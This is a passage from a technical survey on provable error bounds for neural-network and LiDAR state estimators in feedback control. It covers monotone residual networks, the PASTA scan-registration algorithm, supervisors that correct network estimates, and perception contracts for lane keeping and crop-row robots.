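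Like other universal approximation theorems, this one does not show that training finds the weights, and it sets no limit on the depth. It also applies to the differential equation, which a trained network may not resemble. For example, if an engineer initialises each layer with independent random weights, the weights do not vary smoothly with depth. Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Implicit Regularization of Deep Residual Networks towards Neural ODEs* that a network initialised as a discretised differential equation remains one throughout training by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Their result covers any finite training time and, under a further condition, the limit of infinite training.

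### Fitting the samples without losing monotonicity

The sandwich bound requires the map from input to output to be monotone, in addition to fitting the samples. The differential equation has a monotone solution map if raising one component of z never lowers the rate of change of another component, though it may lower that component's own rate of change. With s = 1 and a non-decreasing activation function, this condition holds if all off-diagonal entries of W are non-negative.

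Tabuada and Gharesifard prove that such inputs can approximate every monotone analytic map from n dimensions to n, with an arbitrarily small worst-case error on any closed, bounded domain. They first move each sample in a straight line from its starting point y to its target g(y). Samples overtake one another in individual components only finitely often, because g is analytic. Between overtakings, diagonal matrices W are enough to move the samples to any positions that preserve their current order in every component.

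One sample can overtake another in a given component only if the network has a nonzero off-diagonal weight. Suppose that sample P is at (0, 1), sample Q is at (1, 0), and P has to pass Q in the first component. If the first component moves at speed σ(z₂), where σ is the hyperbolic tangent, P moves at speed 0.76 while Q stands still, so P passes Q after 1.3 time units. P can pass because it is ahead of Q in the second component. If P were behind in both components, no monotone map could reverse their order in either one, but a monotone g would never require that.

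### Maps that are not monotone

Most useful maps are not monotone. For example, under a 90-degree rotation of the plane, g(y₁, y₂) = (−y₂, y₁), the first output falls as the second input rises. Adding y₁ + y₂ to both outputs gives (y₁, 2y₁ + y₂), which is monotone. A network can learn this monotone map, keep the sum y₁ + y₂ in one extra component, and subtract it from both outputs in the last layer.

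The same correction works for every smooth map on a bounded domain. Let κ be the largest magnitude of any partial derivative of g. Adding κ times the sum of all inputs to each output makes every partial derivative non-negative. If a map is continuous but not differentiable, a close polynomial can replace it first. Tabuada and Gharesifard conclude that n + 1 neurons per layer suffice to approximate any continuous map from n dimensions to n dimensions when n is at least 2. They note that embedding a map in a monotone one usually doubles the dimension. They also note that an earlier theorem for deep networks without skip connections needs 2n + 2 neurons.

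A measurement usually has more components than the state, in which case the engineer pads the state with zeros to match its length. With n readings and m state variables, Gharesifard gives the layer width as max(n, m) + 1. For a colour image of 300 by 400 pixels, that is 360,001 neurons per layer, and one full weight matrix has about 130 billion entries.

The subtraction also adds κ times the extra component's error to every output, so the final error can be up to 1 + κ times the largest error in the monotone part.

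### Constraining the weights during training

Marchi and colleagues' 2021 training method builds on this theory. They show that their constraint on the weights works with most common training algorithms, and analyse both the layered network and its continuous-time counterpart.

A layered network can be made monotone by constraining its weights. In the layer z + Σ(Wz + b), the partial derivative of output i with respect to input j is σ′·Wᵢⱼ, plus 1 if i = j, where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. This slope lies between 0 and 1 for ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent, so the layer is monotone if every off-diagonal entry of W is at least 0 and every diagonal entry is at least −1. A chain of monotone layers is also monotone. After each ordinary training step, the algorithm can move any entry outside these limits to the nearest allowed value. For example, it would replace the rows (−1.4,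 0.3) and (−0.2, 0.5) with (−1, 0.3) and (0, 0.5).

The sandwich bound then applies to the actual network, regardless of its depth or whether it resembles a differential equation. The skip connection helps because it allows negative diagonal entries. Without it, every entry would have to be nonnegative.

If the network consists of a monotone part m and a linear part A, the bound needs another term. Cothren and colleagues quote it from Marchi and colleagues as

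3ζ + 2ω(δ) + 2‖A‖δ,

where ‖A‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A. Direct sandwiching improves this bound as well. Since m(y) ≤ m(y⁺), the output p(y) is at most p(y⁺) + A(y − y⁺), and the last term is at most ‖A‖δ in every component. The error is therefore at most

ζ + ω(δ) + ‖A‖δ.

The engineer has to choose how steep the linear part may be. Suppose the true state falls by 1 metre as a single reading rises from 0 to 1, at a constant slope of −1. With A = −0.5, the network can fall by at most 0.5 metres over that range, so ζ is at least 0.25 however long the network is trained. With A = −1, it can fit the samples exactly, and for δ = 0.05 the extra term adds only 0.05 metres to the error bound. With few readings, a steep linear part is the better choice.

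The constraint still makes training harder. Moving forbidden weights back to their limits can undo some of the reduction in training error, and the constrained network can compute a difference between two inputs only through its linear part. Tabuada's abstract for the UCLA project on formally correct perception lists new training techniques for monotone networks among the topics to investigate.

### The network's bound inside a control loop

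In the 2021 letter by Marchi, Bunton, Gharesifard and Tabuada, *Safety and Stability Guarantees for Control Loops With Deep Learning Perception*, networks approximate the controller as well as the observer, according to Cothren and colleagues. A network that replaces the controller k adds an error d to the input, and the loop becomes

dx/dt = f(x, k(x + e) + d).

The loop then has to tolerate both errors. A controller that tolerates any bounded d can still fail because of a small e, as in the cubic plant example.

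Cothren and colleagues also use ℓ for ℓ-observability, which means that ℓ + 1 successive measurements and the ℓ inputs between them determine the state. A network can then estimate quantities that a single measurement does not contain, such as velocity, but the resulting maps are not monotone. If a sensor measures position every 0.1 seconds, the average velocity between two readings is 10 times the second reading minus 10 times the first. For this map, ω(δ) = 20δ and the linear part needs ‖A‖ = 10. To keep the velocity error below 0.1 metres per second with ζ = 0.01, the samples must be at most 3 millimetres apart.

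Cothren and colleagues themselves combined the monotone bound with an ISS proof. Their controller moves a plant towards the equilibrium that minimises a cost. It changes the input gradually in the direction that lowers the cost, and computes that direction from the network's estimate of the state. They assume that the plant settles exponentially fast whenever the input and the outside disturbance are constant. If the controller changes the input slowly enough, the distance z from the optimum satisfies

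‖z(t)‖ ≤ κ₁·exp(−αt/2)·‖z(0)‖ + κ₂·D + κ₃·Δ,

where D is the fastest rate at which the disturbance changes, Δ is proportional to the network's worst-case error, and α and the three κ's are constants. The term in D appears because a changing disturbance moves the optimum itself. The training region has to contain all the allowed initial states. Otherwise, the engineer has to restrict those states so that the trajectories never leave the region.

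For the residual network, the monotone bound replaces the unknown worst-case error. The bound is multiplied by √N, where N is the number of readings, to convert from the largest component to the Euclidean norm. This factor is 600 for the colour image, which is larger than necessary because the padding components are discarded before the estimate reaches the controller. The square root of the number of state variables is enough, which is about 1.7 for a position in three dimensions.

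The paper also gives a result for ordinary feedforward networks and describes its guarantee as tighter. However, that guarantee includes the network's largest error over the whole domain, which an engineer cannot measure from samples. The monotone bound is looser, but all its terms except ω can be computed from the weights and the training data.

### Samples above and below every measurement

Sandwiching a measurement requires one sample below it and another above it in every component. A full grid always provides both, because the lower and upper corners of each cell bracket everything inside it. Cothren and colleagues cite a lemma in the 2021 letter that relates this bracketing to an ordinary covering, in which every measurement has some sample within a distance ρ.

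If subtracting ρ from every component of a measurement y gives a point still in the covered region, that point has a sample within ρ. This sample is below y in every component and at most 2ρ from y. Similarly, adding ρ gives a sample above y. The two samples differ by at most 4ρ, so an ordinary covering is enough if it contains both shifted points, which it may not near the edge of the region.

Camera images do not meet this requirement. When a white spot on a black background moves one pixel to the right, one pixel becomes brighter and another darker, so neither image is above the other in every pixel. In a fixed scene, moving the camera almost always brightens some pixels and darkens others. A new image will therefore rarely lie between two recorded ones in every pixel, however densely the engineer samples camera positions.

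The engineer can use artificial images as the brackets. If one copy of a recorded image has every pixel darkened by δ and another has every pixel brightened by δ, the network's outputs on the two copies bound its output for every image within δ of the recorded one. These bounds can be wide, because all 360,000 values shift in the same direction. If each pixel moves the estimate by 1 millimetre per unit of brightness, a shift of 0.01 in all of them moves it by 3.6 metres. The linear correction has the same problem, because its ‖A‖ is κ times the number of pixels.

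Some range sensors fit the assumption much better. Suppose a robot with a fixed heading drives in an empty rectangular room and measures its distance to each of the four walls. As it moves east, its distance to the west wall grows and its distance to the east wall shrinks. If the engineer negates the east and north readings, all four readings are non-decreasing functions of the robot's two coordinates. Positions that bracket the robot's position then produce readings that bracket its readings, so the samples can form a grid over positions instead of readings.

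With grid spacing δ, the true position lies between the two bracketing positions, and so does the network's estimate, to within the fitting error ζ. The estimation error is therefore at most δ + ζ, a bound that includes no constant for the scene or the network. In a room of 10 by 10 metres, a spacing of 0.1 metres requires 10,201 samples, which take 17 minutes to collect at ten per second. If ζ = 0.02 metres, the error is at most 0.12 metres, whereas the general bound for the same grid is 4.57 metres with Lipschitz constants L_p = 18 and L_h = 5.

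A room this simple does not need a neural network, and small complications break the ordering. If a cabinet half a metre deep stands against the northern half of the west wall, the westward reading drops by half a metre as the robot drives north past the cabinet's corner. A variable heading is worse, because a beam that meets a wall at a right angle gets longer whether the robot turns left or right. The reading is therefore not a monotone function of the heading, even with its sign reversed.

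### Monotone networks that certify safety

Recent work on monotone networks has mostly moved from estimators to safety certificates. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) train networks to represent barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is a function B of the plant's state that is below a threshold at every initial state, above it at every unsafe state, and unable to cross it along any trajectory from an initial state. The plants are also monotone, meaning that a larger state or input never leads to a smaller next state, as in some traffic models. The plant's equations may be unknown, as long as a simulator can compute the next state from any chosen state and input.

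They prove that if every state above an unsafe state is also unsafe, the plant is safe exactly when a monotone barrier certificate exists. This condition holds when unsafe means too many cars on a road, but it fails for staying in a lane, because the safe positions in the middle lie above the unsafe ones beyond the lower edge.

The certificates are Max-Monotone Networks, which can approximate any monotone function. Verification again uses monotonicity to bound values across a cell. If the certificate B and the plant are both monotone, the value of B after one step from anywhere in a cell is at most its value after a step from the upper corner with the largest input. One simulator query therefore covers the whole cell. Under mild assumptions about how the cells divide the state space, the number of queries grows only linearly with the number of state variables. If the algorithm terminates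 successfully, the certificate it returns is valid. The method certified an oscillator network with 13,659 states and a traffic network with 1,000, where competing methods failed to converge or ran out of memory. *Monotone Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025), earlier work from the same group at the University of Colorado Boulder, also achieved linear sample complexity without Lipschitz bounds.

Neither paper bounds the error of a state estimator. A Max-Monotone Network could serve as an estimator with an error bound, since the sandwich bound applies to any monotone map, but the linear number of queries would not carry over. A barrier certificate has to satisfy inequalities and separate the initial states from the unsafe ones, but it does not have to approximate any particular function. An estimator has to be close to the true state everywhere in the domain, so it needs closely spaced brackets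 throughout.

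## A LiDAR algorithm with proven error that supervises a network

A monotone network's error bound requires samples above and below every measurement, and a LiDAR on a turning robot rarely provides them. The UCLA project's other approach leaves the network unconstrained and uses a supervisor to correct its estimates. The supervisor needs its own proven error bound, which the usual LiDAR localisation algorithms lack.

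### Aligning two scans

A robot can locate itself by aligning its current LiDAR scan, a set of points in coordinates centred on the sensor, with a reference scan taken at a known place. Moving the current points onto the reference points takes a rotation R, which gives the robot's heading, and a shift p, which gives its position.

If the correspondence between the points is known, a formula gives the R and p with the smallest sum of squared distances. The problem is harder when the correspondence is also unknown (Jubran, Maalouf and colleagues, *Provably Approximated Point Cloud Registration*). With 720 points per scan, there are 720^720 ways to assign each point of one scan to a point of the other, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

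Iterative closest point (ICP), the best-known method, starts from a guess for R and p. It pairs each point with the nearest point of the other scan, computes the best R and p for those pairs, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Neither step can increase the sum of squared distances, so ICP converges, but possibly to a wrong answer. Suppose a robot drives past a row of identical pillars 1 metre apart. If the initial guess is off by 0.6 metres along the row, ICP pairs each pillar with its neighbour and converges to an answer that is off by 1 metre. The points still fit almost perfectly, so the error can't be detected from the remaining distances.

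Yamamoto and colleagues ran ICP from random initial guesses on pairs of scans from a car. ICP aligned 13.4% of the pairs taken at most 2 metres apart and 0.2% of those taken 10 to 12 metres apart. This test is harsh, because engineers normally get the initial guess from odometry or another sensor, but it shows how much the result depends on that guess.

Some algorithms search over all possible guesses for the best fit, so their result does not depend on the starting guess. However, the best fit is not always the true position. Points in one LiDAR scan also rarely match points in another exactly, because the beams hit different spots on a wall when the sensor moves.

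Marchi, Bunton and colleagues analysed PASTA, the algorithm that supervises the project's network, in *LiDAR Point Cloud Registration with Formal Guarantees* (2022). PASTA needs neither an initial guess nor point correspondences. They described it as, to their knowledge, the first registration algorithm with provable error bounds. That claim is too strong, because *TEASER* (2020) had already given explicit bounds on the rotation and translation errors, although those bounds rely on correct point correspondences.

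### PASTA step by step

PASTA (Provably Accurate Simple Transformation Alignment) compares the regions that the two scans enclose. It first computes the convex hull of each scan, which is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Comparing the points directly would work poorly because a sensor close to a wall records more points on that wall, which pulls the average of the points towards the wall but barely changes the hull.

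For each hull H with area |H|, PASTA computes the centroid and the covariance matrix,

c = (1/|H|) ∫ x dx and Σ = (1/|H|) ∫ (x − c)(x − c)ᵀ dx.

Both integrals run over H. PASTA evaluates them by cutting the hull into triangles and adding up their contributions. If a rotation R and a shift p carry the current hull exactly onto the reference hull, then

Σ₂ = RΣ₁Rᵀ and c₂ = Rc₁ + p,

where 1 marks the current scan and 2 the reference scan. The eigenvectors of Σ are the principal axes of the hull, and the eigenvalues measure how far it spreads along them. Let V₁ and V₂ be the matrices of unit eigenvectors, in the order of their eigenvalues. PASTA's estimates are

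R̂ = V₂V₁ᵀ and p̂ = c₂ − R̂c₁.

A robot scans a rectangular room of 6 by 3 metres. In the reference scan, the long axis points straight ahead and the centroid is at the sensor. In the current scan, the long axis points 30 degrees to the left and the centroid is 2 metres straight ahead. PASTA estimates that the robot has turned 30 degrees to the right and that its position is p̂ = −R̂(2, 0), which is 1.73 metres behind the reference point and 1 metre to the left.

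The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so in two dimensions PASTA finds two candidates that differ by half a turn. In the rectangular room, the other candidate puts the robot in the opposite part of the room, where it would record the same scan. The robot must use other information, such as its last heading, to choose between them. The error bounds apply only to the correct choice.

### The error theorem

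Real hulls never match exactly, because of noise and because the beams miss the exact corners of the room. Let H be the hull of the current scan, and H′ the reference hull after the true rotation and shift have carried it back into the current frame. Three numbers determine the error bound:

- The overlap δ is the area that H and H′ share, divided by the larger of their two areas. It is 1 for identical hulls.
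- The size ρ is the radius of the smallest circle that contains both hulls.
- The eigenvalue gap g is the smallest difference between two eigenvalues of Σ.

If only a small part of the area differs, and that part is at most ρ from the centre, it cannot shift the centroid much. The centroids of H and H′ differ by at most

e_c = 2(1 − δ)ρ.

A similar argument limits the change in the covariance matrix to

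e_Σ = (2(1 − δ) + 4(1 − δ)²)ρ².

Such a change turns the principal axes by an angle whose sine is at most e_Σ/g. The bound grows as the gap g shrinks, because a hull that is almost equally long in two directions has poorly defined axes, and a slight change of shape can rotate them by a large angle.

Marchi, Bunton and colleagues, in *Sharp Performance Bounds for PASTA* (2023), prove that if g > 2e_Σ, then

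‖R̂ − R‖ ≤ √n·e_Σ/g and ‖p̂ − p‖ ≤ √n·(e_Σ/g)·‖c‖ + e_c.

Here n is the dimension of the scans, and ‖c‖ is the distance from the sensor to the centroid of the current hull. In the plane, an angle error of θ corresponds to ‖R̂ − R‖ = 2 sin(θ/2).

They illustrate the theorem with n = 2, ρ = 5 metres, a gap of 1 and a centroid 1 metre from the sensor. If 0.5% of the area does not overlap, e_Σ is 0.2525 and e_c is 0.05. The bounds are then about 21 degrees and 0.41 metres, just above the 0.4 metres that the corridor drone tolerates. If 0.98% does not overlap, 2e_Σ reaches the gap and the theorem no longer applies. Just below that percentage, the bounds are 41 degrees and 0.81 metres.

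The 2022 theorem makes the same assumption but gives a weaker bound, which grows without limit as the assumption gets close to failing. For the same values, the bound is 29 degrees and 0.55 metres at 0.5% non-overlap, and 122 degrees and 1.84 metres at 0.9%. The newer theorem gives 38 degrees and 0.74 metres at 0.9%.

The position bound also grows with the robot's distance from the centroid, because a heading error has a larger effect farther away. With 0.5% non-overlap, the bound is 0.05 metres at the centroid and 1.12 metres when the robot is 3 metres away.

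The 2023 proof wrongly uses r = e_Σ/g as an upper bound on 2 sin(½ arcsin r), which is slightly larger than r. The difference is at most 3.5% under the theorem's assumption, and the factor √n more than compensates for it, so the theorem still holds. In the plane, this factor is unnecessary because both axes turn by the same angle. Without it, the bounds at 0.5% non-overlap fall to about 15 degrees and 0.30 metres.

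### Tests in a control loop and on a robot

In 2022, Marchi and colleagues used PASTA in a simulated control loop. A robot had to follow a wavy path through a convex room of about 6 by 3 metres. Its LiDAR sent out 360 rays and had noise with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The controller updated its input 100 times a second and used an observer to obtain velocities from PASTA's position and heading estimates. The robot started up to 0.75 metres and 45 degrees off the path, then tracked it to within centimetres and fractions of a degree, almost as well as when the controller used the true position and heading.

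PASTA's actual error was at least ten times smaller than the bound throughout, but a designer who wants a proof still has to allow for the full bound.

For the 2023 paper, the team recorded scans in a closed indoor area with several obstacles, using a small wheeled robot whose LiDAR measured 720 points per scan. They aligned each scan with the one that came 1, 10 or 50 scans later and compared the angle error with two bounds. The first bound uses the overlap and size of the hulls, as in the theorem. The second skips the step from overlap to covariance by using the actual change in the covariance matrix.

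| Scans apart | Mean bound from overlap | Pairs that meet its assumptions | Mean bound from covariance change | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0° | 99.1% | 1.4° | 0.6° |
| 10 | 27.9° | 80.5% | 4.4° | 1.9° |
| 50 | 38.8° | 50.0% | 9.0° | 4.1° |

The bound from the covariance change is a little more than twice the mean error at every distance, and all pairs meet its assumptions. The bound from overlap is between 9 and 22 times the mean error, so the step from overlap to covariance adds most of the slack.

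A robot in operation could not compute either bound this way, because both calculations use the true positions and headings. It would need a single worst-case value for the overlap or the covariance change, fixed in advance for the whole operating domain. The resulting bound would be at least as large as the largest individual value, and so larger than these means.

Aligning only neighbouring scans does not avoid the problem, because the robot would have to add up the rotations, and the bounds would add up too. Ten consecutive alignments with a bound of 13.0 degrees each have a total bound of 130 degrees, whereas a single alignment across ten scans has a mean bound of 27.9 degrees.

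### Rooms that PASTA can and cannot handle

For a rectangular room with sides a and b, the eigenvalues are a²/12 and b²/12, so the gap between them shrinks as the room becomes more square. The table shows the theorem applied to four rooms.

| Room | Eigenvalue gap | Angle bound at 0.5% non-overlap | Non-overlap at which the theorem fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 3 m | 2.25 m² | 4.1° | 4.6% |
| 5 × 4 m | 0.75 m² | 11° | 1.8% |
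| 4.5 × 4.2 m | 0.22 m² | 36° | 0.57% |
| 4 × 4 m | 0 | none | always fails |

Making the rectangular room longer lowers the overlap the theorem requires, but only to about 93%, even when the room is extremely long.

No algorithm can determine the heading from a single scan of an empty square room, because four different headings produce the same scan. PASTA can also fail in a room without symmetry. Stretching an irregular floor plan by the right amount along one principal axis makes its two eigenvalues equal. PASTA then cannot determine the heading, even if another algorithm could use the corners to find it.

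Small imperfections use up much of the permitted non-overlap. In the 6 by 3 metre room, if one scan places every wall 1 centimetre too far out, the extra strip makes up 1% of the area and the angle bound is about 8 degrees, although PASTA's actual angle error is zero. If a person stands in front of a corner and hides a triangle with two sides of 1 metre, the hull loses 2.8% of its area and the bound rises to 24 degrees.

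The proof therefore depends on a reliable lower bound on the overlap. Marchi and colleagues suggest estimating this bound from calibration runs with known positions. This again means estimating a worst case from finitely many samples, and the lowest overlap may occur between the calibration positions. However, the overlap has a clear geometric meaning, and the team found the lowest values close to walls and corners, so an engineer knows where to measure most densely. They left open whether a bound can be computed without calibration from the room's size and shape, the LiDAR's resolution and a limit on its noise.

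### Correcting the network's estimate

Suppose PASTA guarantees that the true position p lies within a distance b of its estimate p̂, and let z be the network's estimate. If z also lies within b of p̂, the supervisor leaves it alone. Otherwise it replaces z with the nearest point of the ball of radius b around p̂,

z′ = p̂ + b·(z − p̂)/|z − p̂|.

This correction, a projection onto the ball, never increases the error. The ball lies entirely on one side of the plane that touches it at z′, and z lies on the other side. The directions from z′ to z and from z′ to p therefore form an angle of at least 90 degrees, so

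|z − p|² ≥ |z − z′|² + |z′ − p|².

The correction reduces the squared error by at least the square of the correction's size. Since z′ and p both lie in a ball of diameter 2b, the corrected error is at most 2b, however large the network's error was.

The corridor drone crashed because three estimates in a row were 2 metres too large. With b = 0.2 metres, a supervisor would have cut these errors to at most 0.4 metres, which the drone tolerates indefinitely. With b = 0.41 metres, from PASTA's illustrative values, the limit would be 0.82 metres, which is too much.

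The supervisor can correct headings in the same way, by moving the network's heading to the nearest one within the bound. Headings lie on a circle, where this correction never increases the error if the bound is at most 60 degrees. PASTA's bound in the plane stays below 42 degrees whenever the theorem applies.

Using PASTA alone would limit the error to b, half the limit for the supervised network, so the network is worth keeping only if it is usually more accurate. As a compromise, a designer can project the network's estimate onto a smaller ball of radius s, which limits the error to b + s. The true position may then lie outside the ball, so the correction can make a good estimate worse, but this rarely matters if the bound is very cautious. If PASTA's actual error is at most 0.1b, a ball with s = 0.2b does not change any network estimate whose error is at most 0.1b, and the limit falls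 from 2b to 1.2b.

Marchi and colleagues mention a simpler option that leaves the network's estimate unchanged. By the triangle inequality, the estimate's error is at most |z − p̂| + b. The robot can compute this bound for every scan and slow down or stop when the bound is too large.

Tabuada and Gharesifard tested their supervised network, which they first presented in 2024, on recorded runs, so the corrected estimates did not steer the robot. The test therefore covers the estimator but not the closed loop.

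### Rooms with hidden areas

PASTA's bounds suit convex rooms, where the sensor can see every wall from every position. In an L-shaped room, the hull changes drastically when the robot turns the corner. In 2025, Tabuada and Gharesifard reported an extension, Triangle PASTA, which uses triangles to find the areas that both scans share. It passes only those areas to the original PASTA, which computes the rotation, the shift and the error bounds.

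On the route that ended out of sight of its starting point, every scan was aligned with the first one. Triangle PASTA was more accurate than the original algorithm, especially when the scans overlapped less. However, its bounds also depend on whether the triangles cover the right areas. If one corner of a building is matched to a different but similar corner, the two regions can overlap almost perfectly and still give a wrong position.

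Yamamoto and colleagues extended the idea to three-dimensional scans in PESTO. The algorithm joins neighbouring points into tetrahedra and describes each one mainly by its six edge lengths, which do not change when the sensor moves. It pairs similar tetrahedra from the two scans and computes the rotation and shift that align their corners. It then discards pairs whose surroundings have different centroids or covariances, and returns the alignment with the largest well-fitting overlap.

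PESTO works better on distant scans than the other non-learning algorithms the team tested. It aligned 97.6% of scan pairs at most 2 metres apart and 69.2% of those 10 to 12 metres apart. TEASER aligned 97.3% and 35.2%, respectively.

Its error bounds hold even if the hulls do not overlap, as long as the four corners of the chosen tetrahedron match their counterparts to within a limit that may grow with distance. In a test on 100 scans, the team set this limit to a tenth of the distance plus a small constant, and the bounds were conservative. The limit allows for sensor noise, but PESTO must also have matched roughly the right points, and the user has to judge whether the scans share enough area for that.

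This matters when, as Yamamoto and colleagues propose, PESTO supervises a network that succeeds more often, such as GeoTransformer. When PESTO is wrong, either its bound is wide enough to include the true position or its assumption is false. If the assumption is false, the supervisor may replace a correct estimate from the network with a wrong one. The network's higher success rate doesn't prevent this, because the supervisor can always override the network.

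PESTO is also too slow for a loop with ten scans per second. In another test on data from the same car, it took 0.32 seconds per pair. The team is rewriting it in a faster programming language.

### Learned covariances

Many LiDAR systems represent the uncertainty in their estimates with an error covariance matrix. Dolatabadi, Ayar and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust LiDAR Localization*, trained a network to predict this matrix for ICP from a single scan, before ICP runs. To create the training data, they ran ICP on each scan many times from random starting guesses around the true position and computed the covariance of the resulting errors. The guesses had a standard deviation of 1 metre in each horizontal direction.

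A Kalman filter, which combines successive estimates according to their uncertainty, can use the predictions to give unreliable scans less weight. Compared with a fixed covariance, the predictions reduced the average position and heading error by 0.02% to 10.6% on nine of ten driving sequences and slightly increased it on the tenth. *Neural Error Covariance Estimation for Precise LiDAR Localization* (Dolatabadi, Ayar and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier test on one sequence, in which the average error fell from 3.0 to 2.1 centimetres.

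These predictions describe the typical size of the error but do not bound its worst case. Suppose that 990 out of 1,000 ICP runs are exact and ten are off by 10 metres in the same direction. The standard deviation is about 1 metre. If the error were Gaussian, 99.73% of the values would lie within 3 metres, but the ten bad runs are far outside that range. Even with Gaussian errors, at ten scans per second the error would exceed the 3-metre limit about 97 times an hour. A supervisor that used this limit as b could push a correct estimate away from the true position.

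Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry With On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level*, also found covariance-based limits overconfident. Their system combines ICP with motion sensors and assumes only that the noise of each sensor stays within fixed limits. It uses these limits to compute an ellipsoid that should contain the true position. The ellipsoid always contained the true position in their experiments with several kinds of robot.

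A supervisor could use such an ellipsoid in the same way as PASTA's ball, since the projection argument works for any convex region that contains the true position. The guarantee holds only while the sensor noise stays within its limits. The calculation also approximates ICP's response to noise with a linear formula, and covers the approximation error with the largest deviation found in random samples, enlarged by a safety factor. Finally, it assumes that ICP has found the right alignment. If ICP has matched the wrong pillar in a row, a small ellipsoid around its answer excludes the true position.

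## Requirements on the estimator that vary with state and environment

Most of the bounds so far are single numbers for the whole operating domain, but errors depend on where the machine is. Suppose an aircraft's camera sees a runway 45 metres wide, and an object 1 metre wide fills one pixel at a distance of 1,000 metres. From 2,300 metres away, the runway is about 20 pixels wide. If the network misjudges that width by one pixel, its distance estimate is off by about 120 metres, and a one-pixel error in the runway's sideways position puts its estimate of the aircraft's sideways offset off by 2.3 metres. From 230 metres away, the same mistakes cause errors of only 1.2 metres and 0.23 metres.

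A single bound for the whole approach ignores the network's accuracy near the runway, where the aircraft needs it most.

### The small-gain condition

Suppose a machine steers towards a marker that its camera observes, and let x be its displacement from the marker. A simple model of an error that grows with distance is

|e| ≤ e₀ + c|x|.

If the loop has a constant gain Γ, its lasting deviation d is at most Γ(e₀ + c·d). As with Dean and colleagues' bound on the distance from the training data, it follows that

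d ≤ Γe₀/(1 − Γc), provided that Γc < 1.

The requirement Γc < 1 is the small-gain condition.

The scalar loop dx/dt = −2x − 3e has a gain of 3/2, so c must stay below 2/3. With e₀ = 0.1 and c = 0.2, the lasting deviation rises from 0.15 to about 0.21. The limit on c is exact for this loop, because if the estimate is always too low by 0.1 + cx, a positive x follows dx/dt = −(2 − 3c)x + 0.3, which settles if c is below 2/3 and grows without limit otherwise. Recovery also slows, with the decay rate dropping from 2 to 1.4 when c is 0.2.

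For the cubic plant dx/dt = x³ + u, the controller u = −2x̂³ − x̂ has a gain from estimation error to state of at most 5s, where s is the size of the error. It therefore tolerates errors of up to c|x| for any c below 1/5. The true limit is about 0.206. The cancelling controller u = −x̂³ − x̂ does not guarantee global stability for any c above 0. If its estimates are 1% too small, the state diverges from every initial value with |x| > 5.8.

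A bound that grows linearly is still crude, because a network's error may be large in one region and small in the next. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) choose state-dependent bounds that make the final safety guarantee as tight as possible. On the mountain car, a benchmark in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, they obtained tighter guarantees than earlier methods. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to a one-tenth-scale racing car with LiDAR. Both methods estimate the bounds from samples, so the bounds hold only with high probability.

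### Perception contracts

All these proofs start from the network's error and check whether the controller tolerates it. With a perception contract, the engineer instead first works out which estimates the controller can tolerate at each state, then uses these as the specification for the network.

A contract is a map M that assigns a set M(x) of allowed estimates to each state x. Let w list environmental conditions such as brightness and sun angle, and let p(h(x, w)) be the network's estimate at state x under those conditions. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things:

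- Conformance: p(h(x, w)) lies in M(x) for every state in the domain and every allowed environment.
- Correctness: the loop meets its safety requirement even if the controller receives the worst estimate in M(x) at every step.

Correctness and conformance together imply that the real loop is safe, as long as it stays in the domain. Ordinary verification tools can prove correctness because it involves only the plant, the controller and M. Conformance involves the camera, the surroundings and the network.

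The corridor drone shows how much a contract can relax the requirement. Between scans the drone moves from offset p to p − 0.1p̂, and it must stay within 0.5 metres of the midline. This holds exactly when

10p − 5 ≤ p̂ ≤ 10p + 5.

On the midline, any estimate between −5 and 5 metres is safe. At p = 0.5, beside the wall, the estimate must lie between 0 and 10 metres, so an underestimate of more than 0.5 metres is unsafe. A uniform error bound would have to be 0.5 metres.

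The contract allows the first two of the three bad estimates in the earlier crash. The third, which made the drone hit the wall, was 1.62 metres at an offset of −0.38 metres, where the contract's upper limit is 1.2 metres.

This contract does not guarantee stability, though. A network that always returns zero satisfies it, and the drone then stays wherever it starts.

### Lane keeping and crop rows

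*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) constructs such sets for camera-based steering and calls them safe abstractions. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) develops the method. The method divides the state space into cells and uses a chosen invariant that the next state must satisfy. In each cell, linear regression predicts the network's output from the true value, which captures any systematic bias. An optimiser then finds the distance from this prediction to the nearest estimate that would break the invariant. M(x) is a ball around the prediction whose radius is slightly less than this distance, so it contains only safe estimates.

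This construction guarantees correctness. As a further check, the team replaced the network with M in C code for the controller and the vehicle, then used the program verifier CBMC to prove the invariant for that code.

They only estimate conformance. For each cell, they measure the fraction of test images whose estimates lie in M(x), which they call precision. By Hoeffding's inequality, with N independent test images, the true fraction is at least the measured one minus

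√(ln(1/δ)/(2N))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 300 images and δ = 0.1, this margin is 0.062.

The first test used a simulated electric car driving at 2.8 metres per second in a lane 4 metres wide. LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings, supplied the car's sideways offset and heading. The test images showed roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. With the finest division, into 160 cells, precision exceeded 90% in several cells. Precision was higher when the test included only two-lane roads. It was very low around the centre of the lane, and in some cells no estimate was allowed.

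The cells around the centre are empty because the invariant requires that the tracking error never grow. For the corridor drone at a positive offset p, the same rule would allow only 0 ≤ p̂ ≤ 20p. One centimetre from the midline, the estimate would have to lie between 0 and 20 centimetres, and on the midline it would have to be exact. When Hsieh and colleagues required only that the tracking error stay below a fixed limit, the empty cells around the centre disappeared. The empty cells in two corners of the tested range remained because the states there really are unsafe.

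The second test used a simulated farm robot that drives between rows of corn or tobacco and hits the plants if it strays more than 0.38 metres from the midline. The same pattern appeared across five kinds of field.

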